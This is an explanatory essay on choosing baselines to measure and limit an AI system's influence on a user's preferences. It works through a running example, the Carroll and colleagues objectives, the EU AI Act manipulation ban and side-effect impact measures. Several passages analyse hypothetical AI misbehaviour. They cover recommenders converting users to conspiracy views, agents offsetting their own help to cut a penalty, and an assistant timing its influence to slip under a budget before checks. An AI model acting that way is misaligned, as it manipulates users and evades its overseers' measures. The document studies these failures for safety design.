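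Removing the assistant at first use gives the shift of 0.20. Kanwal and Tran in effect make the same choice by starting both of their policies at the first step of the interaction. Choosing a later date counts part of the assistant's influence as Nadia's own change. Suppose that by the end of June she has reached 0.60, and would finish the year at 0.62 if the assistant vanished then. The shift from July onwards is 0.08, and the assistant's effect in spring is now part of the baseline. Designers who restarted the comparison every month could approve an assistant that moved her by 0.02 each time, or 0.24 in a year.

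Stopping using an AI also differs from never having used one. If Nadia stops using an assistant that has planned her weeks for a year, she may have lost the habit of planning them herself and may miss the company. Kanwal and Tran describe a study in which researchers randomly assigned people to deactivate Facebook before the 2018 US election. Those people became less polarised, followed the news less and reported greater well-being. The study measured the effect of leaving Facebook after years on it, and people who had never joined might differ from both those who left and those who stayed.

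Removal at birth makes sense only if "the AI" means more than one recent product. If Nadia is 30, recommender systems have probably chosen some of her videos since she was a teenager, and they may have influenced even her January weight of 0.40. But without them she might have trained for a different profession and never received these two offers. The earlier we remove the AI, the more of her life changes, and the fewer of her present preferences have a counterpart to compare them with. For a child who has talked to an AI since learning to speak, first use comes soon after birth, so there is no earlier set of preferences to start from.

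### Other people's AI

If only Nadia loses access to AI, her colleagues still ask their assistants about pay and repeat the advice at lunch. Her newspaper still uses AI to choose and write stories, and her employer still sets targets for people who have an assistant. These effects of other people's use are called *spillovers*, and they explain why she ends at 0.50 without her own assistant but at 0.42 when no one has AI.

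We can't infer what would happen if everyone went without AI from what would happen if one person did. In an example from Lewis with the same structure, no harm would have followed if I had shirked my duty, but harm would have followed if you and I both had.

How the total of 0.28 divides between Nadia's own assistant and everybody else's depends on which world we start from. If we start from the actual world and remove her assistant, it accounts for 0.20 and everybody else's for 0.08. If we instead started from the world without AI and gave an assistant to Nadia alone, and she ended at 0.57, her assistant would account for 0.15 and everybody else's for 0.13. The two divisions differ because the influences reinforce each other. The assistant's remarks about salaries influence her more when colleagues have been saying the same thing. Neither starting point is more correct, so anyone reporting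 the assistant's share should say which world they started from.

Some effects appear only at the larger scale. Kanwal and Tran cite research in which generative AI tools improved individuals' creative work but made the group's work less diverse. Taking the tool away from one writer would show how much it had helped that writer, but would barely restore the group's variety. Kanwal and Tran also expect the problem to get harder with many users, because their preferences develop together through shared surroundings and social feedback.

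Spillovers often make an influence look smaller than it is, because they make users and non-users more alike. The same can happen between two feeds on one account. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) warns that if an algorithm applies what it learned in one feed to the other, the feeds converge and the estimated difference shrinks towards zero. In that audit, the estimated reduction in left-leaning content was 21.7% on the first day and 6.2% over the first week. Spillover between the feeds could explain why the estimate fell, but so could other causes.

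The bias can also run the other way. If applicants with assistants win most of the well-paid jobs, a Nadia who has no assistant might give up on a high income and decide that she never wanted it. That would lower her baseline, so the assistant would seem to have raised her interest in money by more than it did.

### Preferences about the AI itself

By December Nadia wants her assistant to stop quoting salaries late at night, doesn't want it to read her messages to her sister, and would be sorry to lose it. She has none of these preferences in the world without the assistant. A system that served only the preferences on her natural path would therefore not take into account her objection to its reading the messages.

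Robert Shope described the general mistake in *The Conditional Fallacy in Contemporary Philosophy* (1978). People make it when they define a fact by what would happen under some condition, but overlook that the condition would change the fact. Suppose we call a room quiet if a person standing in it would hear nothing. An empty room with creaking floorboards is quiet, but it fails this definition because anyone who walked in would hear the boards. We try to find out what Nadia wants by imagining her without the assistant, but without it she would no longer want some of those things.

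This problem does little damage to measurement. Nadia gives some weight to income in every candidate world, so researchers can measure that weight and leave out her opinions of the assistant. The problem is much more serious when the baseline determines what counts as good help, because her wishes about the AI include most of her views on how it should treat her.

One repair is to keep the assistant in the counterfactual world but stop it from discussing careers. Nadia would then still object to it reading her messages, but she wouldn't ask it to stop quoting salaries at night, because it would never quote any. The repair therefore fails for careers, the topic under examination.

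We could also split her preferences, taking those about income and free time from the natural path and those about the assistant from Nadia as she is now. That protects her messages, but it also leaves the assistant free to influence how she feels about it. If the assistant made her so attached that she cancelled evenings with friends to talk to it, the system would treat this attachment as her own authoritative preference. People who worry about AI companions worry about this kind of change in particular.

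Moral philosophers have met a similar problem. Some define what is good for a person as what that person would want if fully informed, but a fully informed person has no wish to learn anything more. Peter Railton instead asked what the informed self would want the actual, less informed self to want. To apply this here, we would describe Nadia's real situation to the Nadia who never had an assistant and ask what she would wish for her counterpart. She could certainly object to the reading of private messages. But she would be judging a product she has never used if she said whether to keep the assistant, and it isn't obvious that her view should override that of someone who has used it for a year.

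Comparing two worlds that both contain AI works best for measurement. Shi and colleagues could find a baseline for the wish to discuss personal issues with an AI because their comparison group also used ChatGPT. Likewise, the baseline for Nadia's attachment to her assistant could be how attached she would be to the rival's. This comparison shows only whether one product creates more attachment than the other, not whether both create too much.

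### What "amplification" is measured against

Researchers who study social media have a version of the same dispute. They often say that recommender algorithms "amplify" some content, such as outrage or the posts of one political party, and critics ask which neutral feed they have in mind. *Lecture II* (2024), on justice in the distribution of attention, makes the critics' point that amplification presupposes a baseline, which is hard to define.

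Several possible baselines correspond to Nadia's worlds. One is a feed without personalisation, such as the one Twitter kept for a held-out group of users. A feed like this that shows the newest posts first favours accounts that post constantly, so it isn't neutral even though nobody ranks the posts. It also depends on which accounts people follow, and they may have found those accounts through recommendations. In that case, using the feed as a baseline is like taking away Nadia's assistant after it has introduced her to half her contacts.

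Another candidate is the user's own history, which works like Nadia's January weight. *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (2025) measured how much recommenders amplified items with content warnings, compared with users' own histories. In one test, a recommender that picked items at random amplified them most, so random choice, another standard that might seem neutral, was the least neutral option by this measure.

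*Lecture II* also objects that recommendation is only one part of a platform. Users can follow accounts directly, designers decide what is easy to find, and it is debatable whether a boost is algorithmic when a chief executive orders engineers to give it to certain people. The lecture proposes a scale from zero to one for *active amplification*, the distribution of posts to more users in more visible ways. Zero might mean that the platform shows a post to nobody, and one that it shows the post to everybody. The scale doesn't need a neutral feed for comparison. However, it measures how much attention the platform gave a post, and many people who complain of amplification want to know how much more attention the post got than it would have otherwise.

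Another way to reduce the problem is to compare groups with each other. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) calls the amplification of two groups essentially equal if a person drawn at random from the first group is as likely to have the higher amplification as a person drawn at random from the second. This comparison doesn't require deciding what level of amplification would be fair, but each person's amplification is still measured by comparing two particular feeds.

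The critics are right that "the algorithm amplified this" is incomplete, but naming the alternative makes the claim clear and testable. The alternative doesn't have to be neutral. "Users see twice as much of this as they would in a feed sorted by date" helps someone choose between those two feeds, even if sorting by date has its own faults.

The human tutor whom Kanwal and Tran suggest as a comparison for educational systems is openly not neutral. They write the gap between an AI and its reference, at time *t*, as

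Δ(*t*) = *d*(average preferences under π, average preferences under π₀),

where π is the AI's policy, π₀ is the reference policy and *d* is a measure of distance. In education, π₀ would be the tutor's way of teaching.

The choice of π₀ can determine whether a cap on preference shifts allows an AI. Suppose a student's interest in mathematics would end the year at 0.25 without a tutor, at 0.55 with a human tutor and at 0.60 with an AI tutor. The shift attributed to the AI tutor is 0.35 if the baseline is no tutor and 0.05 if it is the human tutor, so a cap of 0.10 would forbid the AI tutor under the first baseline and allow it under the second. An AI tutor so dull that the student stayed at 0.25 would pass if compared with no tutor, but fail if compared with the human tutor, because it had influenced the student too little.

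That seems right for teaching, since we send children to school partly to change what they care about. But most children have no private tutor, so this baseline is a standard of acceptable influence, not a forecast of what would have happened without the AI. It is much like the default that Beckers and colleagues use in their definition of harm. Someone also has to choose the tutor, and a tutor who treats mathematics as a route to a high salary would set a different standard for the same software than one who treats it as a pleasure.

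Kanwal and Tran also separate the AI's actions from the *interaction structure*, which is how the system presents information, frames options and asks for input. Designers control this structure, and replacing π with π₀ does not necessarily change it. If Nadia's app opens every morning with a chart of her savings, a comparison of policies may keep the chart in both worlds and miss its effect. The lecture's complaint about platforms applies here too, and the remedy is to state whether the baseline includes the chart.

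### A legal test in the European Union

Courts and regulators may have to choose a comparison world when they apply the EU's AI Act. Article 5(1)(a) bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if the technique thereby causes them to take "a decision that they would not have otherwise taken", in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The amendments of July 2026 kept this wording (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

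The article doesn't define "otherwise". The best guide is the European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, though the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices* page notes that they are not binding. For manipulative techniques, the guidelines refer to decisions that people would normally not have made without the techniques, so the baseline is a world where the AI is still present but behaves properly. For deceptive techniques, they refer to behaviour that would not have happened without exposure to "the interaction with the AI system" or to the deceptive content. The first alternative removes the whole conversation.

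The difference could decide a case about Nadia. Suppose her assistant gave her a slanted comparison of the two jobs, she took the city job, and the move did her significant harm. If a fair comparison would have brought her to 0.60, she would have taken the city job anyway, so the slant did not cause a decision she would not otherwise have taken. If we instead remove everything the assistant said about careers, she is at 0.45 and takes the local job, so the condition is met. If we remove the assistant entirely, she is at 0.50 and could go either way. For manipulation, the world with the fair comparison fits the guidelines best, and it also makes sense to hold the company responsible only for the slant, not for offering advice.

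Each of these readings keeps the rest of Nadia's life the same. The European Commission excludes distortions of behaviour caused by external factors that the company could not control or reasonably foresee, for example when a user becomes depressed because of events in their personal life. The test also leaves AI in society. If every assistant on the market nudged people towards higher pay, an authority would still examine each system's own techniques.

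Under the guidelines, by analogy with EU consumer law, authorities should normally ask whether the technique is likely to impair the decisions of an "average" individual in the group it targets. Consumer law describes the average consumer as reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. Authorities use their own judgement about the typical reaction rather than a statistical test, so nobody has to show that some percentage of people changed their minds. The effect need not have happened yet, provided there are sufficient signs that it is likely. Authorities therefore don't have to reconstruct Nadia's own path.

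An average person is a poor stand-in for Nadia, however, when an assistant has spent a year learning about her. It may have noticed that she envies her brother, and mention his salary whenever she hesitates. Most people would not be swayed by the remark. Under the guidelines, authorities may examine the effect on specific individuals where the average perspective proves difficult or ineffective, as with highly personalised manipulation. For assistants that remember their users, this exception could easily become the usual case, and the authorities would again need to know what one particular person would have done.

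Because the article concerns decisions, it also treats shifts of preference unevenly. If an assistant manipulates Nadia so that her preference for the city job rises from 0.52 to 0.70, she prefers that job both before and after, so her choice between the two offers gives no grounds for applying the ban. A much smaller shift, from 0.49 to 0.51, does change her choice.

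## A formal definition of the natural path and the objectives built on it

A judge can work out case by case what a person would "otherwise" have done, but training an AI to respect a baseline requires a definition that a computer can apply. In 2024 Carroll and colleagues gave one by extending the *Markov decision process*, the usual mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step. That model scores each step with a fixed rule, called the reward function. In their *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*, the scores come from a person whose standards can change, partly because of what the AI does.

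### The parts of the model

- *S* is the set of states the outside world can be in. For Nadia, a state might record which job offers are still open.
- Θ is the set of *cognitive states* the person can be in. A cognitive state θ covers everything that affects how the person judges events, including preferences, beliefs and emotions.
- *A* is the set of actions the AI can take, such as mentioning a salary or saying nothing.
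- *T* is the transition function, *T*(*s*ₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | *s*ₜ, θₜ, *a*ₜ). It gives the probability of each next state and next cognitive state, given the present ones and the AI's action.
- *R* is a family of reward functions, one for each θ. Each gives the score that a person in that cognitive state would assign to the AI's action and its result.

*T* captures the AI's influence, because the person's next cognitive state depends on the AI's action. The family *R* allows two versions of one person to judge the same event differently. We write *r*ₜ(θ) for the score that a person in cognitive state θ would give to step *t*. If Nadia's assistant shows her a salary chart in June, that step might score low by her January outlook and high by her December one. The model does not specify which score should count.

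In practice, a reward function here is whatever the best available learning technique would infer from the person at that moment. Carroll and colleagues would rather not count a change of belief as a change of reward function, but they doubt that any technique can fully separate the two. So if the assistant tells Nadia that the city job involves weekend shifts, and she likes the job less as a result, her reward function in the model may change even though only her beliefs have.

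The baseline comes from the inaction policy, which we can write as π₀ because it is one choice of reference policy. If a run has *H* steps, the person's path is the sequence θ₀, θ₁, and so on up to the last step. The *natural reward evolution* is the probability distribution over such paths when the AI follows the inaction policy:

P(path | π₀).

This is the natural path in mathematical form. A policy π *influences* the person if it produces any other distribution:

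P(path | π) ≠ P(path | π₀).

The definition covers the whole path, so it counts the assistant's influence on Nadia in October even if Marta would have led her to the same outlook by December. It has no threshold, so a policy that gives Nadia a one-in-a-million chance of a new outlook counts as influencing her, just as one that converts her does. It also doesn't distinguish good influence from bad.

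Carroll and colleagues say that an objective creates an *incentive* to influence if every policy that is optimal for it influences the person. This is broader than the control incentive that Farquhar and colleagues set out to remove, because it includes side effects. For example, an AI rewarded only for behaving randomly gains nothing by changing anyone, but its objective still creates an incentive to influence people under this definition if random behaviour happens to change them. Carroll and colleagues chose the broad definition because they doubted that side effects are harmless in general.

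### Bob and the conspiracy videos

In their main example, an AI can either show a man called Bob conspiracy theories, which we can imagine as videos, or do nothing. The videos make him a conspiracy theorist by the next step. If the AI does nothing, he keeps his original outlook or returns to it. These are the scores he gives to each action:

| | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy videos |
|---|---|---|
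| Bob with his original outlook | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

The original Bob doesn't want the videos, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist. Once converted, he would want them even if he recovered. No policy is best by both sets of scores, so designers have to choose which set to use.

One option is to let Bob judge each step as he is at that step, and to maximise the total:

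maximise E[ Σₜ *r*ₜ(θₜ) ],

where E means the average over everything that might happen. Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks come close to this, since each click reflects the user's outlook at the time.

With this objective, the AI converts Bob whenever the run is longer than two steps. The first video scores −100 because original Bob judges it, and each later one scores 100 because converted Bob does. Over two steps, showing the videos scores 0 in total, compared with 20 for doing nothing. The totals are 100 and 30 over three steps, and 800 and 100 over ten. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version of this result for settings with two reward functions and an irreversible change. If the person's average score after the change is higher than the AI could achieve without it, changing the person is optimal in any sufficiently long run.

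The calculation adds one Bob's −100 to another Bob's 100 as if both used the same scale. A defender of the objective could reply that nothing has gone wrong because converted Bob is content, but another example from the paper makes the shared scale harder to accept. A person's first outlook gives 5 points to inaction and 0 to being influenced, and the second outlook gives 25 and 20. Both versions of the person prefer inaction by 5 points. Yet over ten steps, inaction scores 50, while influencing the person at every step except the last scores 185, because the second outlook scores both options higher. The AI therefore chooses to influence the person, which neither version wants.

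If we instead score each step by Bob's preferences on the natural path, the AI gains nothing by converting him. Without the AI, he would keep his original outlook throughout, so every step with a video scores −100 and every step without one scores 10. The scores he would give after being converted don't count toward the total.

Judging by Bob's starting preferences would give the same result here, but not if he started as a conspiracy theorist. An AI that judged by his starting preferences would then show him videos forever, which is lock-in. On his natural path he recovers after one step, so an AI that judged by that path would show him one more video and then stop.

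Following the natural path doesn't always seem so wise. In a companion example, Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She rates being left alone at 10 and a nudge at −100 when tired, but at −100 and 100 when energised. The numbers and transitions are the same as Bob's, so the natural path leaves her on the couch. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana but not want the recommender to convert Bob. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no rule based only on the mathematical structure can satisfy both intuitions.

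### Judging by natural-path preferences

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, and three of them build on the inaction baseline in ways that matter here. The first is the one that protected Bob:

maximise E[ Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ | π₀) × *r*ₜ(θ) ].

We score each step from every outlook the person might have had by then without the AI, then average the scores, weighting each by that outlook's probability. If Nadia would have been at 0.45, 0.55 or 0.65 in December with equal probability, each of those outlooks gets a weight of one third in scoring what the assistant does that month.

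The objective fails in an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He does nothing to pursue it, but his AI assistant could motivate him. If he becomes a poet, he will hate it and score each step of that life at −10.

Without the assistant, Derek would remain an ambitious man who writes no poems. The objective therefore uses the ambitious Derek's scores at every step, and the ambitious Derek wants to be a poet. So the assistant pushes Derek into poetry and keeps him there. Over a hundred steps, he loses 1,000 points by the standards he holds at the time, but this loss does not affect the assistant's score.

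The assistant has moved Derek far from his natural path, though someone who thinks good poems are worth some misery may side with the ambitious Derek. The objective removes any reward for the change in his preferences itself, but it still rewards actions that change them as a by-product.

A similar problem arises with a recommender that can show either news or clickbait. Clickbait gets a higher score at first but leaves users disillusioned, and they give lower scores from then on. If "do nothing" means showing news, users on their natural path stay trusting. The recommender is judged by those trusting users, who would click every time, so the disillusionment it causes never counts against it and it shows clickbait at every step.

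The objective also gives the AI no credit for helping people become better than they would have been without it. For example, a therapy chatbot might help someone stop believing that they deserve to be treated badly. If they would have kept believing it without the chatbot, the objective scores the result by the preferences they would have had with that belief.

### Forbidding any departure from the path

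The second objective returns to moment-by-moment satisfaction but allows only policies that leave the natural path intact:

maximise E[ Σₜ *r*ₜ(θₜ) ] subject to P(path | π) = P(path | π₀).

This solves Derek's problem because the assistant may not change his outlook by making him a poet. It also bars the assistant from converting Bob, no matter how much he would enjoy the videos afterward.

But the condition requires exact equality, in probabilities as well as outcomes. If Nadia's three paths are equally likely without the assistant, they must stay equally likely with it. An assistant that made sure she ended at 0.55 would violate the condition, even though she might well have ended there anyway.

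Very little useful help leaves a person's outlook this unchanged. An assistant could probably renew Nadia's train ticket, but it could hardly discuss her job offers, since any remark might change what she thinks, and even correcting a belief may count as a change in the model. A tutor who made a student slightly more curious would also violate this objective. In all five examples for which Carroll and colleagues list the best policies, the best policy under this objective is inaction.

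### Acting only where every version of the person agrees

Carroll and colleagues designed the third objective to allow some influence without having to decide which influence is legitimate. It considers every *reachable* cognitive state, meaning every state that the person has some chance of entering under at least one policy. Let *V*(π, θ) be the expected total score of policy π if a person in cognitive state θ judged the whole run. The AI may follow π only if

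*V*(π, θ) ≥ *V*(π₀, θ) for every reachable θ.

Among the policies that pass, the AI must choose one that is *Pareto efficient*, meaning that no other passing policy is better by one version's scores without being worse by another's. Carroll and colleagues call the combined rule ParetoUD, where UD stands for "unambiguous desirability".

Their example of success is Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The AI can encourage either career or leave Taylor stuck. The stuck Taylor, the future cook and the future teacher disagree about which career is best, but all three think that staying stuck is worst. So the AI may encourage either career, even though doing so would change Taylor's outlook, but it must not leave Taylor stuck. As it stands, the rule doesn't determine which career to encourage, so an arbitrary tie-break would decide.

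Bob's case shows why the rule often permits only inaction. By original Bob's scores, each video replaces 10 points with −100, so he vetoes any policy with a small chance of showing one. Converted Bob scores ten steps of inaction at −1,000, but he can't veto it, because the rule uses inaction as the baseline for judging every other policy. The rule protects Bob from manipulation, but it would protect a bad status quo just as well.

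Suppose that without help Nadia would take the local job, which scores 0.4 on pay and 0.7 on free time, and that her weight on income could reach anything from 0.1 to 0.9. The rule allows the assistant to negotiate a raise that brings the pay score to 0.5, because she is better off at all of those weights. If the assistant gets her the city job instead, she is worse off at every weight below 0.50, so the rule forbids it, even if her actual weight is 0.70 and would have been 0.70 without the assistant.

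The reachable weights include those that only a manipulative assistant could produce. A more persuasive assistant can therefore bring about more versions of Nadia, each with a veto. These extra vetoes reduce the help it is allowed to give, even if it never manipulates her.

Kanwal and Tran object that inaction always meets the standard, which makes the rule trivial without further guidance on how to evaluate changes of preference. Inaction does always pass the first test, since no policy is worse than itself, but it fails the second whenever some other policy is better for one version of the person and worse for none, which is why the AI can't leave Taylor stuck. Kanwal and Tran are probably right, however, that the rule would often recommend inaction in real situations, because a real person has many possible outlooks and a policy fails the first test if it is worse than inaction according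 to any one of them.

The table gives the best policy for each objective in four of the examples. The clickbait row covers runs of one or two steps.

| Example | Moment-by-moment satisfaction | Natural-path preferences | No departure from the path | Every version agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | Show conspiracy videos | Do nothing | Do nothing | Do nothing |
| Diana | Nudge her | Do nothing | Do nothing | Do nothing |
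| Derek | Do nothing | Push him into poetry | Do nothing | Do nothing |
| Clickbait | News, then clickbait at the last step | Clickbait | News | News |

Derek does better under moment-by-moment satisfaction than under his natural-path preferences, while Bob does worse. The two stricter objectives avoid both failures, but in every case in the table they lead the recommender to show news, which is its "do nothing" action. Carroll and colleagues found the same trade-off across all eight objectives: each either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

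### Whether an AI can do nothing

All three objectives depend on the inaction policy, which Carroll and colleagues acknowledge is hard to specify in practice, since a recommender has to show something. In the clickbait example, they treat showing news as the "do nothing" action because they expect a site that ranks posts by votes to show news by default. They call this choice "somewhat arbitrary".

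The choice of baseline can reverse which behavior an objective rewards. If the site showed clickbait by default, its users' natural path would lead to disillusionment, and a recommender required to preserve that path would have to disappoint them.

An assistant in a conversation has a similar difficulty. If Nadia asks which job would leave her with more money after rent, any answer may influence her, and so may a refusal to answer. Silence also differs from having no assistant, since she ended the year at 0.45 with an assistant that stayed silent on careers and at 0.50 without one. If "do nothing" means silence, an assistant that left her at 0.50 would count as having influenced her.

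Carroll and colleagues still consider the inaction policy useful for analysing AI systems in theory. They think designers should be more cautious about influence where it is especially hard to say what inaction would mean. That advice is reasonable for someone deciding whether to release a system, but it doesn't help someone choose a particular π₀ for the formula.

### A budget for influence

Kanwal and Tran allow some influence and limit its size. In their proposal, the AI tries to increase its best estimate of the person's well-being, subject to several constraints. One of these, *bounded influence*, limits Δ(*t*), the gap between average preferences under the AI's policy and under the reference policy. Here θₜ stands for the person's preferences alone, since Kanwal and Tran model beliefs separately. If it is a single number like Nadia's weight on income, the gap can be the ordinary difference,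 ignoring its sign. The constraint has two parts:

Σₜ Δ(*t*) ≤ *B*, and Δ(*t*) ≤ δ for every *t*.

*B* is a budget for the whole period, and δ is a cap that applies at each step. Kanwal and Tran don't specify a value for either.

Numerical limits let the designers permit a little influence, which the rule of exact equality did not allow. An assistant that moved Nadia's expected weight from 0.55 to 0.57 for a month would use 0.02 of its budget.

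However, the budget adds up the gap at every step rather than measuring the total amount of change, so a lasting shift keeps using up the budget after the influence has stopped. Suppose an assistant moves Nadia 0.05 above her baseline in January, never influences her again, and the difference lasts. With monthly steps, this uses 0.60 of the budget by the end of December. The same shift made in December uses only 0.05. An assistant with a tight budget could therefore wait to influence her until the end of the year, just before anyone checks the result.

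The length of a step matters too. If the designers measured Nadia daily, a gap of 0.05 that lasted all year would use 18.25 instead of 0.60, so we can't interpret a value for *B* without knowing how often they measure.

### What an average can hide

Imagine 100 people who, without the AI, would all give income a weight of 0.5. The AI persuades 50 of them that money hardly matters and the other 50 that almost nothing else matters, so half end at 0.1 and half at 0.9. Everyone has moved by 0.4, and the two groups may now find it hard to understand each other.

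The average is still 0.5, so Δ(*t*) is zero and the AI passes even if both *B* and δ are zero. But under the 2024 definition, the AI has influenced these people. Without the AI, each person would have been at 0.5 with probability 1, but now each is at 0.1 or 0.9 with probability one half for each value.

The same thing can happen with one user. If Nadia's baseline weight is 0.5 and an assistant is equally likely to send her to 0.1 or 0.9, her expected weight is also 0.5, and the constraint registers no influence. Each term in the total gap is an average over all the courses of events that might occur, although Kanwal and Tran write the gap as though it belonged to a single one, so a policy can stay within its budget while changing every individual a great deal.

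Measuring the distance before taking the average would solve this. Each of the 100 people is 0.4 from the baseline, so the average distance is 0.4. Designers could also record each possible weight as a separate entry, with a 1 for the weight the person holds and a 0 for the others. The averages would then be the shares of people at each weight, which would show the split. Kanwal and Tran leave the representation open, so their formula could detect the split, but not with the single number used in Nadia's example.

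The 2024 definition can also miss influence when the natural path is uncertain. Suppose the 100 people all start at 0.5, and that without the AI half would drift to 0.1 and half to 0.9. If the AI sends each of them to the opposite end, everyone finishes 0.8 away from where they would have been. But half still end up at 0.1 and half at 0.9, so the distribution is unchanged, which counts as no influence under the definition. To detect the influence, we would need to know where each person would have ended up without the AI.

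### Gap or speed

Kanwal and Tran introduce the cap δ to limit how fast preferences change, and describe it as the largest shift allowed in a single step. But the formula for Δ(*t*) compares two policies at the same moment, rather than one moment with the next.

Suppose δ is 0.10 and each step is a month. One assistant moves Nadia 0.10 above her baseline within the first month and holds her there. It passes, although the whole change came at once. Another moves her by 0.01 a month, which is slow enough for her to notice and reconsider, but it fails in the eleventh month, when the gap reaches 0.11. A third takes her from 0.10 above her baseline to 0.10 below it in one month. That change of 0.20 is twice the supposed maximum, but the assistant passes because the gap is 0.10 before and after.

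To limit speed, we have to keep track of the direction of the gap. For a single number like Nadia's weight, let

*g*(*t*) = E[θₜ | π] − E[θₜ | π₀],

and require that *g* change by no more than some amount *v* from one step to the next:

|*g*(*t*) − *g*(*t* − 1)| ≤ *v*.

With *v* at 0.02, the first and third assistants fail and the slow one passes. Changes that would have happened anyway don't count, because they move both averages equally. If Nadia has a child in April and wants more income for that reason, *g* doesn't change. Designers would still need the cap on the gap itself, because an assistant that moved her by 0.01 every month for years would never exceed the speed limit.

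## Baselines from research on AI side effects, applied to preferences

A cap forbids any shift above a certain size. Researchers who study side effects usually penalize change instead, using what they call an *impact measure*. Their agent may alter its surroundings but loses points for departing from a baseline state, so a change is worthwhile only if the task is worth more points than the penalty. Researchers designed impact measures for robots that might break things. In small simulated worlds, they found that a badly chosen baseline can make an agent behave very oddly. Most of the problems they found have a counterpart in Nadia's year.

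### Putting a price on change

In the version that Krakovna and colleagues tested in their 2018 paper, the agent receives this total at each step:

*r*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) − β × *d*(*s*ₜ₊₁; *s*′ₜ₊₁).

Here *r* is the reward for the task, *s*′ is the baseline state, *d* measures how far the actual state *s* is from it, and β is the weight on that distance. In their examples, β should be large enough that taking the shortest route across a room isn't worth breaking a vase that stands on it, but small enough that making an omelette is worth breaking some eggs.

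Suppose that finding Nadia a better job earns her assistant 10 points and requires raising her weight on income by 0.20. Prolonging the conversation by mentioning her brother's salary earns 0.1 points and raises that weight by 0.01. The job is worth the penalty if β is below 50, and the remark is worth it if β is below 10. Any β between 10 and 50 therefore discourages the remark but still allows the assistant to find her the job.

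Designers won't know these figures in advance. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, warn that designers who lower β step by step may jump from a value at which the agent does nothing to one at which it does damage. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed weight with one that adjusts during use, and gives formal guarantees on how often violations occur. Designers who use this method still have to choose the baseline.

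### Three baselines

Let *s*ₜ⁽ᵏ⁾ be the state at step *t* if the agent acts as it really did for the first *k* steps and does nothing after that. The three main baselines are then:

- the *starting-state baseline*, *s*′ₜ = *s*₀, which is the state when the agent began;
- the *inaction baseline*, *s*′ₜ = *s*ₜ⁽⁰⁾, which is the present state of a world where the agent never acted;
- the *stepwise inaction baseline*, *s*′ₜ = *s*ₜ⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾, which is the present state of a world where the agent skipped only its latest action.

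For Nadia, the state is her weight on income. It starts at 0.40, would have reached 0.50 by December without the assistant, and actually reaches 0.70. The third baseline also depends on when the assistant influenced her. Suppose the assistant raised her weight by 0.05 in each of March, June, September and December, and each increase lasted. If it had not influenced her in December, her weight would have ended the year at 0.65.

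In the table, β is 1. The values in the January column hold if the assistant leaves her alone that month and her natural path stays at 0.50.

| Baseline | Comparison weight in December | December penalty | Penalty the next January | How the assistant can reduce the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | Hold her at 0.40 |
| Inaction | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 | Push her back to 0.50 |
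| Stepwise inaction | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0 | Stop pushing her |

In their 2022 work on recommenders, Carroll and colleagues applied the first two baselines to preferences. They called a user's initial preferences a "very crude" standard and favored the preferences the user would have developed naturally.

### Saving the sushi

Krakovna and colleagues tested the starting-state baseline in a simulated sushi restaurant. A conveyor belt moves a dish of sushi one square each time the agent acts, and a hungry customer eats the sushi when it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square elsewhere in the room, and it can get there equally fast whether or not it takes the sushi off the belt on the way.

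When the agent was penalized for departures from the starting state, it interfered, in the original sense of the term, by taking the sushi before the customer could eat it. An eaten dish can never return to the belt, so the agent would have been penalized for the customer's meal if it hadn't prevented it.

In Nadia's case, 0.10 of the 0.30 penalty comes from her own development. The assistant could avoid that part by keeping her at 0.40, which would be lock-in.

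Judging help by Bob's starting preferences also led to lock-in, but there the old preferences determined what counted as good help, whereas under this penalty the agent tries to preserve the old state. An assistant could keep serving the preferences Nadia had in January after they have changed, or it could try to stop them from changing.

One measure that Krakovna and colleagues tried based the penalty only on how hard it was for the agent to return to the starting state. The agent left the sushi alone, but only because the belt never runs backwards, so the penalty was at its maximum whatever the agent did and taking the sushi could not reduce it. The same measure gives the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. A penalty of 1 whenever Nadia differs from her January self would also have this defect, because once she had changed at all, the assistant could change her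 further without increasing the penalty.

### Putting the vase back

In a second simulated world, the belt carries a vase that will break if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off. With the inaction baseline and most of the measures tested, the agent took the vase off, collected the points and then put it back on the belt to break. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so keeping it intact counted as a departure from the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting. Only measures that ignored reversible changes reliably prevented it, because they didn't penalize taking the vase off the belt, so the agent had no penalty to undo by putting it back.

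Now suppose Nadia had asked the assistant to help her stop undervaluing her pay, and its four pushes were the help she wanted. In December she signs the contract for the city job and the assistant receives its reward. In month 13 it can earn nothing more from the task, but it still incurs a penalty of 0.20 for every month she stays at 0.70. It can end the penalty by reminding her how much she used to enjoy her evenings, until she is back at 0.50.

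By then Nadia has moved, given up the local job and perhaps signed a lease. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) suggests that undoing a recent change may do little damage, but that reversing an old one can cause severe harm because people have made decisions that rely on it. The assistant would return Nadia to a weight at which she is indifferent between the two jobs, when she can no longer have the local one.

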